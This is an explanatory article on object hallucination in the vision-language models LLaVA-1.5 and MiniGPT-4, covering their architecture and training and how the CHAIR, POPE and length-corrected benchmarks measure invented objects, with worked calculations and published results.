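# Object hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4

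## The two models and what object hallucination means

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes an image as input and answers in text. Such models often describe objects that are not in the image, or say they are there when asked. Researchers call this object hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open vision-language models from 2023, both hallucinate objects, and many experiments on the causes and remedies use one or both models.

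*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the model, gives its own example. MiniGPT-4 reported white tablecloths in a picture that has none, which is an object hallucination in the usual sense. The model also got the position of the windows wrong. Because the windows exist, that mistake is not an object hallucination, and the paper discusses it separately as a weakness in spatial understanding.

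### What counts as an object hallucination

The term "object hallucination" is older than either model. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, applied it to small captioning networks, one of which wrote that a woman on a cell phone was sitting on a bench when there was no bench. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied it to models like MiniGPT-4. They studied only whole objects and left errors about an object's number, attributes or position for later work.

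Other authors use the term more broadly. In the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) divide object hallucination into category, attribute and relation errors, and illustrate all three with one description of a photograph. The description mentions benches, a fence and clouds that are not in the photograph, which are category errors. It gives the wrong colour for the blossoms, which is an attribute error. It also says that people are standing around a woman and watching her, which is a relation error because the people are in the photograph but are not doing that. Bai and colleagues class miscounting as an attribute error, and note that some authors treat it as a separate type.

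A paper that reports less "object hallucination" may mean fewer invented objects or fewer wrong colours, and the reader has to check which. CHAIR and POPE, the two measures that researchers apply most often to LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, cover only invented objects. CHAIR counts them in written captions, and POPE uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. *RelCheck* (2026) describes the hallucination subset of a third benchmark, MME, as having separate scores for existence, count, position and colour, each from 60 yes-or-no questions on 30 images.

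Leaving an object out is not hallucination under any of these definitions. Rohrbach and colleagues explain that a caption is a summary, so nobody expects it to list everything. They also cite evidence that human judges mind false statements more than missing ones, and that many visually impaired users of automatic captions value correctness over coverage. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects.

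A test for object hallucination needs a record of what each image contains. Most tests of these two models use COCO, a large collection of photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled objects from 80 categories. COCO also has captions written by people, which mention some objects the labels miss but skip many that the labels include. For example, annotators labelled "dining table", while caption writers also use "table" for coffee tables and side tables. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using the labels or the captions alone produced falsely high hallucination rates.

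COCO has only 80 categories, and "tablecloth" is not one of them, so a test restricted to those categories would miss MiniGPT-4's mistake. Both models were also trained on COCO photographs, so these tests mostly measure object hallucination on a familiar kind of picture.

### From image to words in LLaVA-1.5

Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 from a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). An image passes through them in that order.

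The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. LLaVA-1.5 first converts the image to a square of 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP then divides the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and starts with one vector for each patch.

CLIP then refines these vectors through 24 attention layers. For each patch, an attention layer computes a weight for every patch in the image and uses the weights to mix information from those patches into the patch's own vector. A pale patch that could be cloth, paper or snow may pick up information from a plate or a table leg elsewhere in the picture. The output is still one vector per patch, 1,024 numbers long, but each vector now includes information from outside its own 14-by-14-pixel patch.

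A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token by a vector of a fixed length. The projector converts visual features into vectors of that length. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a two-layer perceptron (MLP): it multiplies each patch's vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers going in and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers coming out; the larger figure belongs to the version with 13 billion parameters. Each output vector is a visual token. It occupies a place in the input as a word would, though it need not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. (Usage varies here as well. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook, calls the encoder's vectors visual tokens before any projection.)

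The language model is Vicuna 1.5, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA 2, with either 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. It receives the 576 visual tokens and the tokens of the user's request as a single sequence. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which are separate attention calculations running side by side. Attention works as it does in CLIP, except that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A word in the middle of the answer can therefore draw on the visual tokens, the request, and everything the model has already written.

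From the vector at the last position, Vicuna computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper on the original LLaVA, write the probability of a whole answer of L tokens as a product. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid \text{image}, \text{request}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{request}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

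where x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th token of the answer. The model produces one token, adds it to the input, and computes the next set of probabilities. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token. That makes the output repeatable, which is why the LLaVA-1.5 developers used it in their evaluations.

Suppose a caption has reached "a table with a white", and the model gives "tablecloth" a probability of 0.4, "plate" 0.3, and other words the rest. Greedy decoding picks "tablecloth" because it is the most probable word, even though the alternatives have a combined probability of 0.6. If the table is bare, "tablecloth" is an object hallucination, and it becomes part of the input for the rest of the caption. Some of the 0.4 may come from pale patches in the image and some from the language prior, meaning the words a language model expects from the text alone, but separating the two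 contributions takes further experiments.

### The same path in MiniGPT-4

MiniGPT-4 also uses Vicuna as its language model, but Vicuna receives much less of the image. The vision encoder is a ViT-G/14 from EVA-CLIP, a larger relative of CLIP. It divides each 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid, giving 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

A Q-Former, a small transformer that compresses an image's features into a fixed number of vectors, sits between this encoder and the projector. It comes from an earlier model that Li, Li and colleagues built at Salesforce and described in *BLIP-2* (2023). The Q-Former starts from 32 "queries", vectors of 768 numbers that are learned in training and are the same for every image. The queries exchange information with one another in every block, and in every second block they also use attention to collect information from the encoder's patch vectors. The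 later parts of the model receive only the 32 finished vectors, whatever the size of the image. *BLIP-2* describes this as an information bottleneck, intended to pass on what is useful for producing text and drop the rest.

A single linear layer then multiplies each of the 32 vectors by a learned matrix to convert it to the vector length Vicuna takes as input. The prompt places the converted vectors between two markers that show where the image begins and ends, and the written instruction follows. Vicuna then calculates next-word probabilities the same way as in LLaVA-1.5.

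Vicuna reads 576 visual tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5, 18 times as many as the 32 it reads in MiniGPT-4. Each LLaVA-1.5 token comes from a particular image patch, so a researcher can identify which tokens cover the region where an object should be. This cannot be done directly in MiniGPT-4, because each of its tokens comes from a query that can gather information from anywhere in the image.

### How the two models were trained

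Both recipes start from separately pretrained parts and have two training stages. In the first stage, the model learns to caption images, which trains the projector to output vectors that Vicuna can use. The second stage is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on requests about images paired with the desired answers.

| Model and stage | What is trained | Examples | Length and time |
|---|---|---|---|
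| LLaVA-1.5, stage 1 | Projector | 558,000 image-text pairs | One pass in batches of 256; about 6 hours on eight A100 processors |
| LLaVA-1.5, stage 2 | Projector and Vicuna | 665,000 instruction examples | One pass in batches of 128; about 20 hours on eight A100s |
| MiniGPT-4, stage 1 | Linear layer | About 5 million image-text pairs | 20,000 steps of 256 pairs; about 10 hours on four A100s |
| MiniGPT-4, stage 2 | Linear layer | About 3,500 detailed descriptions | 400 steps of 12 examples; about 7 minutes on one A100 |

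Neither recipe changes the vision encoder, so if CLIP or EVA-CLIP fails to register an object, neither training stage can correct that. MiniGPT-4 also keeps Vicuna's weights frozen and trains only the linear layer, so the word patterns Vicuna learned all come from its earlier training on text. LLaVA-1.5 updates Vicuna in the second stage, so a tendency to mention certain objects could come from Vicuna's original training on text or from the 665,000 examples used in that stage.

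The table understates MiniGPT-4's visual training. Its Q-Former had already been trained for 330,000 steps on a dataset of 129 million images that included COCO. The 5 million pairs in the table were used only to fit the Q-Former's output to Vicuna.

LLaVA-1.5's second stage used about 190 times as many examples as MiniGPT-4's, and they were far more varied. The largest group was 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about COCO images, which came from the original LLaVA and were all written by a text-only language model. Another 40,000 were conversations without any image. Most of the rest came from academic datasets for answering questions about images, reading text in them or locating regions, and many of those had an added instruction to answer in a single word or phrase. MiniGPT-4's examples were all long descriptions, drafted by the model itself after stage 1 and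 then cleaned up, and none called for a short "no".

### LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 are different models

The original LLaVA came out in April 2023 and LLaVA-1.5 in October 2023. They share a basic design, so a reader can easily confuse their results.

The original LLaVA uses images of 224 pixels, a single linear layer as projector and an earlier Vicuna. Its first training stage used 595,000 pairs, and its instruction tuning made three passes over the 158,000 generated examples. LLaVA-1.5 raised the resolution to 336 pixels, which more than doubles the number of patches. It also replaced the linear projector with the two-layer one, moved to Vicuna 1.5 and added the academic question-answering datasets.

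The original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 behave very differently on yes-or-no questions. In the paper that introduced POPE, Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA, at 13 billion parameters, whether various objects were in COCO images. It answered "yes" to between 95 and 99 per cent of the questions, depending on how the absent objects were chosen, although the correct answer was "no" for half of them. The LLaVA-1.5 developers acknowledge this bias and attribute it to the lack of such questions in the older model's training data. On the hardest version of POPE, they report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 70.1 for the original LLaVA and 84.2 for LLaVA-1.5, both at 7 billion parameters. A model that always answered "yes" would score 66.7, which is close to the original LLaVA's score but too far below LLaVA-1.5's for the newer model to be answering "yes" almost every time.

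"LLaVA says yes to everything" is therefore a fair summary of the original LLaVA but not of LLaVA-1.5. Other early results may not apply to LLaVA-1.5 either, because the best-known hallucination studies of 2023 tested the original. Some later papers still use the original, including *RelCheck* (September 2026), which runs its experiments on the 13-billion-parameter version. Papers also sometimes shorten "LLaVA-1.5" to "LLaVA". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) does this, but it describes an input of 576 patches, which is the number LLaVA-1.5 uses. When a paper doesn't state the version, the image resolution and the type of projector usually identify it.

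### Why researchers still use them in 2026

Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but they are still useful for research because they stay the same. Anyone can download the weights, record the activity of every layer, change one component, rerun the test and compare the outcome with three years of earlier results. In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a new correction method against ten earlier ones on LLaVA-1.5 and two other 2023 designs. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) tested on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and one other model.

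Object hallucination has persisted in models released since 2023. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much more recent open model, describe 500 COCO images with greedy decoding. By the standard count, 50.0 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's captions and 57.8 per cent of Qwen3-VL's contained at least one hallucinated object. Qwen3-VL's captions averaged 402 tokens against 118 for LLaVA-1.5, which left more room for mistakes, and many of its apparent errors came from the counting script, which, for example, counted the colour orange as the fruit. After Wang and Lai removed such miscounts, the figures were 49.4 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and 46.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL.

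Explanations of object hallucination may carry over to newer models less well than the hallucination itself does. Wang and Lai also looked for signs of hallucination in the models' internal activity. One signal tracks how far the model's internal state has drifted from the image since the caption began. Another measures how much each new object mention differs from earlier ones. They scored each signal by how often it ranks a hallucinated object as riskier than a real one, so 0.5 is chance. The drift signal scored 0.72 on LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.51 on Qwen3-VL-8B, so a detector built on it would have been nearly useless on the newer model. The novelty signal scored 0.53 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.71 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

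## Counting absent objects in written descriptions

The standard test for written descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which checks the objects a description names and disregards its wording. Rohrbach and colleagues devised it in 2018 because captions could score well on existing measures by resembling human captions, even if they named something absent from the image. For the photograph with the invented bench, the false caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, one of those measures, while a correct caption from another model scored 0.54.

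Rohrbach and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate captions of 500 images from one to five. They found that adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised the correlation with those ratings slightly, from 0.28 to 0.32. The captions in the study averaged about nine words, whereas LLaVA-1.5 often writes descriptions of a hundred words.

### How CHAIR works

Rohrbach and colleagues released a script that splits a caption into words and makes plurals singular. It then applies hand-written rules for pairs of words, so that a "hot dog" is not a dog and a "baby elephant" is an elephant rather than a person. Next it looks up each word in a list of synonyms, which has one line for each of the 80 COCO categories. The line for "cat" also has "kitten", "feline" and "tabby", and the line for "person" has dozens of words, including "chef" and "snowboarder". The script ignores any word that is not on the list.

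Finally, the script checks each category it has found against a record of the image. The record combines COCO's object labels with any categories that the same word matching finds in the human captions. If a category is missing from the record, the mention is a hallucination. Two scores follow:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

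In CHAIR<sub>I</sub> and CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, the I stands for "instance" and the S for "sentence". Captions in 2018 were usually one sentence long, but LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 often produce several, so for these models CHAIR<sub>S</sub> is the share of whole descriptions that contain at least one false object. Papers usually give both scores as percentages, and lower is better.

The script counts every mention, including repeats, and adds up the mentions from all captions before it divides. It does not penalize wrong counts, such as a description of six chairs when the photograph shows only one.

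### A worked example

*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes LLaVA-1.5-7B's response to a request to describe a photograph in detail. The model described a small cat sitting on a white toilet and looking around, with a bathtub next to the toilet, a shower curtain in the background, and a sink on the right. Xing and colleagues identify the bathtub and the sink as hallucinations.

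| Word | Mentions | On CHAIR's list? | In the photograph? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | Yes | Yes | 2 correct mentions |
| toilet | 2 | Yes | Yes | 2 correct mentions |
| sink | 1 | Yes | No | 1 hallucinated mention |
| bathtub | 1 | No | No | Not counted |

"Shower curtain" is not on the list either, so the score is the same whether or not the curtain is real. CHAIR<sub>I</sub> for this description is 1 out of 5, or 20 per cent, provided COCO's record of the image has no sink. If "bathtub" were on the list, the result would be 2 out of 6, or 33 per cent. If the model had stopped before its last sentence, the score would have been 0 out of 4, and the description would have counted as free of hallucination even though it included the nonexistent bathtub.

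A second description in the same paper shows the effect of repetition. LLaVA-1.5-7B described a pizza on a table with a bottle of beer, and invented a knife and a cup. It mentioned the pizza five times, the table three times and the other three objects once each, so CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is 2 out of 11, or 18 per cent. That is slightly better than the score for the cat description, although the pizza description has twice as many false objects on the list. Counting each kind of object once would reverse the order, with 40 per cent for the pizza and 33 per cent for the cat. For the two descriptions together, CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is 3 out of 16, or 19 per cent, and CHAIR<sub>S</sub> is 100 per cent.

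### What the word list misses and misreads

Rule-based word matching of the kind CHAIR uses misses many objects besides bathtubs. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, listed by hand all the objects in 100 captions that the original LLaVA had written for COCO images. Word matching found only 59 per cent of them, and in two captions it found none. The missed objects, which went unchecked, included both real and hallucinated ones, so the figure does not show how far CHAIR understates the hallucination rate.

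Datta and Sundararaman then gave the captions to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, with five worked examples of how to pick out objects. Together with the rules, it found every object, and 97 per cent of what it picked out was an object. Its few errors were words such as "night" in "night scene".

COCO has no labels for objects outside its categories, so these have to be checked another way. Datta and Sundararaman had four vision-language models vote on whether each object was in the image, and counted a tie as absent. The vote was right for 93 per cent of 259 such objects named in another model's captions. Two of the four models, MiniGPT-4 and the original LLaVA, were right 85 and 88 per cent of the time on their own. This method covers more objects than CHAIR, but it relies on models that also hallucinate.

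Word matching can also produce false alarms. The synonym list treats "seat" as a chair, "container" as a bowl, "notebook" as a laptop and "bow" as a tie. A correct description of a motorcycle's seat, a ship's containers or the bow of a boat can therefore add a hallucination to the score. The rules include an exception for toilet seats but not for motorcycle seats. The script also ignores negation, so "there is no dog" counts as a mention of a dog. These mistakes matter more in long descriptions, which have more words that can be mismatched. In 2023, Li and colleagues similarly pointed out that nobody had adapted CHAIR's parsing rules to the way vision-language models write.

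### The same model under different prompts

Li and colleagues' second objection to CHAIR was that its scores depend heavily on the prompt. They used "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image", which most people would treat as equivalent requests. The table gives their results for MiniGPT-4, the original LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another 2023 model with a Q-Former.

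| Model | Prompt | Average length | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Short caption | 24.7 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Brief description | 116.2 | 9.2 | 31.5 |
| Original LLaVA | Short caption | 64.3 | 10.5 | 32.7 |
| Original LLaVA | Brief description | 90.7 | 18.8 | 62.7 |
| InstructBLIP | Short caption | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| InstructBLIP | Brief description | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

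The second prompt more than tripled MiniGPT-4's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> and almost doubled LLaVA's. Earlier, smaller captioning models scored between 8.8 and 13.0 on CHAIR<sub>S</sub>. MiniGPT-4 looks about as reliable as those models under the first prompt and far worse under the second. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words under both prompts, and its scores barely changed.

With the second prompt, MiniGPT-4 wrote longer descriptions than LLaVA but had about half LLaVA's hallucination rate on both measures, so length does not explain all the differences in the table.

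Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on MiniGPT-4 and got similar numbers. They asked for a description "as detailed as possible" and, separately, for one of fewer than 20 words. The detailed descriptions averaged 175 words, with a CHAIR<sub>I</sub> of 9.6 per cent. The short ones averaged 28.8 words, over the limit, with a CHAIR<sub>I</sub> of 7.2 per cent. Descriptions from BLIP-2, the source of MiniGPT-4's vision encoder and Q-Former, averaged 6.5 words, with a CHAIR<sub>I</sub> of 1.3 per cent.

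### Published figures for LLaVA-1.5

Xing and colleagues report a full set of figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set and the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." They tried two limits on the number of tokens and two ways of choosing words, greedy decoding and beam search. Beam search keeps several candidate texts (five in this case) and returns the most probable one. Recall is the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions.

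| Decoding | Token limit | Average length | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 512 | 97.2 | 12.9 | 46.2 | 80.3 |
| Greedy | 64 | 54.9 | 6.2 | 21.0 | 66.3 |
| Beam search | 512 | 96.1 | 13.9 | 49.4 | 79.9 |
| Beam search | 64 | 52.7 | 5.8 | 18.2 | 64.0 |

With the same prompt and weights, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> ranges from 18 to 49 per cent. The token limit has by far the largest effect. It cuts the model's usual description off after 64 tokens, often before the end, rather than making the model write more concisely.

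The choice of decoding method has a smaller effect, and its direction depends on the length limit. Beam search raised CHAIR<sub>S</sub> by about three points for full descriptions and lowered it by about three for truncated ones. Rohrbach and colleagues found that beam search generally reduced hallucination in the captioning models of 2018, but it did not do so in LLaVA-1.5's full descriptions.

Other papers use slightly different settings. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) also draws 500 random validation images and allows 512 tokens, with both greedy decoding and beam search. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) has the same token limit but uses a different prompt, "Please help me describe the image in detail." Even this small change in wording may affect the results, since Li and colleagues got different results from two similar prompts.

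Even with identical settings, two papers can report different rates because they sampled different images. With 500 captions and a true rate near 46 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way. For the difference between two separate samples, it is about 6 points. Wang and Lai's 50.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding is 3.8 points above the 46.2 per cent in the table, a gap that chance could explain. An improvement of two or three points over a figure from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method works. A comparison should test the model with and without the method on the same images, using the same prompt and limit.

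### Why longer descriptions score worse

CHAIR<sub>S</sub> rises with description length even if the model is equally reliable throughout, because every extra mention is another chance for error. If each mention has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, a description with three mentions has a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>) of containing at least one false object, and a description with ten mentions has a 65 per cent chance. Real errors are not independent, but the same effect applies.

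CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, so extra mentions alone would not raise it. But it doubled for LLaVA-1.5-7B when Xing and colleagues raised the output limit from 64 to 512 tokens. Under greedy decoding, the first 64 tokens are the same under both limits, so later mentions must be hallucinated more often. If the model names objects at an even rate, about 22 per cent of the later mentions are hallucinated, compared with 6 per cent of the earlier ones.

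In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious relation between average caption length and hallucination. This need not conflict with the later results, because the 2018 study compared different models that all wrote short captions, so there was little variation in length to produce a relation.

Shorter descriptions also leave more out. The 64-token limit reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 46.2 to 21.0 per cent, but it also reduced recall from 80.3 to 66.3 per cent. Zhu and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether captions covered all the objects and relations in a human caption. MiniGPT-4's captions did so for 66.2 per cent of 5,000 images, and BLIP-2's for 27.5 per cent. BLIP-2 had a low hallucination rate, but its captions usually left out part of what a person would mention.

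Datta and Sundararaman report hallucination and coverage together, for 2,000 COCO images and the 13-billion-parameter versions of three models:

| Model | Objects per caption | Recall (%) | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.22 | 62 | 4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.91 | 78 | 33 |
| Original LLaVA | 4.97 | 85 | 51 |

InstructBLIP has the lowest hallucination rate, but it names fewer than half as many objects as the others. Comparing MiniGPT-4 with LLaVA is more informative because they name almost the same number. MiniGPT-4 hallucinates in far fewer captions, but its recall is seven points lower. Readers need recall and average caption length alongside CHAIR scores to tell whether a model with a lower score identifies objects more accurately or just mentions fewer of them.

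### Comparing models at the same length

Cutting every description at the same point, as the 64-token limit does, makes lengths similar but tests unfinished text. In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (NeurIPS 2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues let the models finish and correct for length afterwards, using a method they call LeHaCE.

They asked 12 models to describe the same 256 COCO images, using 25 different prompts. The prompt greatly affected the length of the descriptions. MiniGPT-4's averages ranged from 17 to 94 words, and LLaVA's from 18 to 112. InstructBLIP averaged 100 words under some prompts, though it wrote only about eight in Li and colleagues' test.

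Each prompt gives one point for each model, with average length on one axis and the CHAIR score on the other. Wei and colleagues fit a straight line through a model's 25 points by least squares:

$$h(\ell) = \alpha + \beta\,\ell$$

Here ℓ is the length in words, h(ℓ) is the estimated hallucination rate at that length, β is how much the rate rises with each extra word, and α is the intercept. For MiniGPT-4's CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, the line is 2.83 + 0.322ℓ, which gives 28.6 per cent at 80 words. The points lie close to the line for CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, whose correlation with length is 0.96 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.94 for LLaVA. For CHAIR<sub>I</sub>, it is 0.82 for both models.

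| Model | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> at 20 words (%) | At 40 (%) | At 60 (%) | At 80 (%) | Rise per extra word (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 28.6 | 0.32 |
| LLaVA | 14.5 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 0.29 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 | 37.5 | 0.53 |

InstructBLIP is the best of the three at 20 words and the worst at 80. Its large lead in Li and colleagues' table came mostly from its very short descriptions. MiniGPT-4 stays ahead of LLaVA at every length in the table, so brevity alone doesn't explain its advantage on COCO images.

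Wei and colleagues cite the paper on the original LLaVA for the model in the LLaVA row, so the figures can't be taken as results for LLaVA-1.5. The figures also disagree with earlier measurements of the original LLaVA. At an average length of 90.7 words, the fitted line gives a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of about 35 per cent, whereas Li and colleagues measured 62.7 per cent. Differences in the model version, decoding or images could explain the gap, and correcting for length does not correct for these.

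Wei and colleagues repeated the test on NoCaps, a captioning dataset that doesn't use the COCO photographs on which these models usually train. At 80 words, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> was 59.8 per cent for MiniGPT-4, roughly double its COCO figure, and 53.4 per cent for LLaVA, roughly one and a half times its COCO figure. This reversed the models' order on COCO, where LLaVA had the higher score. Different annotations may explain part of the increase. Even so, a low score on COCO is a poor guide to how often a model will hallucinate on less familiar pictures.

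To test the method's stability, Wei and colleagues compared its results across separate sets of prompts. With eight prompts per set, MiniGPT-4's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> varied by about 12 per cent of its mean with simple averaging and by 3 per cent with the fitted line. With only three prompts, the line could be unreliable, as with LLaVA's CHAIR<sub>I</sub>, which varied by 23 per cent with the line and 16 per cent with averaging. With four or five prompts, the line was more stable than averaging in nearly all cases.

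LeHaCE needs more than one prompt, but most papers on LLaVA-1.5 use only one. When its scores come from CHAIR, it also uses CHAIR's word list, so the bathtub is still not counted. Recall remains useful even after correcting for length, because two descriptions of equal length can cover different numbers of real objects.

### AMBER, Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench

The AMBER benchmark tests attributes and relations as well as the existence of objects, and Wei and colleagues note that it does not use a language model as judge.

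Object HalBench is closer to CHAIR. It uses COCO images and reports the share of descriptions that contain hallucinated objects and the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. Unlike CHAIR, it uses a language model to extract the objects from the text, which helps with wording that a fixed synonym list would miss or misread, but it still depends on COCO's labels.

MMHal-Bench consists of questions about images, and GPT-4 grades the answers against reference answers. GPT-4 can penalise an answer for mentioning a bathtub that isn't in the image, without needing a word list that includes "bathtub". It can also penalise a wrong colour or count. POPE's yes-or-no questions can be scored without a word list or a grader.

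## Asking yes-or-no questions about objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks a model direct questions instead of having it describe an image. The tester shows the model an image, asks "Is there a chair in the image?" and compares the answer with COCO's labels. Answering "yes" when there is no chair counts as an object hallucination. Li and colleagues designed the test in 2023 as a more stable alternative to CHAIR.

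### How POPE works

Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 images with more than three labelled objects from COCO's validation set. Each image has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, for a total of 3,000 questions. The correct answer is "yes" for half of them.

The difficulty of the test depends on which absent objects it asks about. A giraffe is easy to rule out in a photograph of a kitchen, but a refrigerator is plausible. Li and colleagues made three versions of the test, which choose the absent objects differently. The random version uses any three COCO categories that are not labeled in the image. The popular version uses the three most common categories in the dataset that the image lacks. The adversarial version uses the absent categories that most often appear in the same images as the objects in the picture. *Token-Set Choice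 Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) gives the example of a snowboarding scene, which leads to a question about skis.

All three versions use the same images and the same questions about present objects (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025, *RePOPE*). Differences between a model's three scores therefore come almost entirely from the questions about absent objects.

Li and colleagues also extended the test to images from two question-answering datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, using an automatic segmentation tool to label the images. POPE has three versions for each of the three sources, for a total of 27,000 questions according to *Mask What Matters* (2026). The scores below are for the COCO questions unless otherwise noted.

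### Turning answers into scores

Every answer falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are present objects that the model confirms, and false negatives (FN) are present objects that it denies. True negatives (TN) are absent objects that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are absent objects that it confirms. Only the false positives are hallucinations. The usual scores, which *Beyond Logits* (2026) sets out for POPE, combine the four counts:

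$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions about present objects that it answers with "yes". Li and colleagues chose F1, which is high only if both are high, as POPE's main score. They also report the yes-rate, the share of all questions that the model answers with "yes", which should be 50 per cent.

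Li and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 on the adversarial questions. Its recall was 83.27 per cent, which means it confirmed 1,249 of the 1,500 present objects. Its yes-rate was 66.67 per cent, or 2,000 "yes" answers in all, so the other 751 were about absent objects.

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,249 | 251 | 1,500 |
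| Object absent | 751 | 749 | 1,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Accuracy is (1,249 + 749) / 3,000, or 66.6 per cent. Precision is 1,249 / 2,000, or 62.5 per cent, and F1 is 2,498 / 3,500, or 71.4 per cent. MiniGPT-4 answered yes for half of the absent objects, which is no better than chance. By the same calculation, it wrongly answered yes 687 times on the popular version (46 per cent of absent objects) and 405 times on the random version (27 per cent).

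A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7, with 100 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision, so a score of 71.4 is not far above that baseline. Always answering "no" gives the same accuracy, 50 per cent, but an F1 of zero. F1 therefore favours a yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows.

Ranking models by F1 alone can favour one that barely distinguishes present objects from absent ones. On the adversarial questions for GQA images, MiniGPT-4 answered 64.2 per cent correctly and had an F1 of 61.8. The original LLaVA answered 49.8 per cent correctly, because it said "yes" to 99.4 per cent of the questions, but its F1 was higher, at 66.4.

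### Scores for LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4

The next table shows results from Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Jayakumar and Thilak. Liu and colleagues developed LLaVA-1.5, and Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with its weights compressed to four bits so that it would fit on a laptop-class processor.

| Model | Tested by | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | Yes-rates, same order (%) |
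|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | Li and colleagues | 78.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 55, 64, 67 |
| Original LLaVA, 13B | Li and colleagues | 68.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 95, 97, 99 |
| Original LLaVA, 7B | Liu and colleagues | 76.3 | 72.2 | 70.1 | Not given |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Liu and colleagues | 87.3 | 86.1 | 84.2 | Not given |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | Liu and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.2 | 84.5 | Not given |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B, 4-bit | Jayakumar and Thilak | 87.1 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 41, 43, 45 |

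On the adversarial version, the original LLaVA answered "no" for only 25 of the 1,500 absent objects in Li and colleagues' test, while LLaVA-1.5-7B did so for 1,318 in Jayakumar and Thilak's. The main reason is probably that LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning included short-answer questions. Doubling the size of the language model made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.5's scores.

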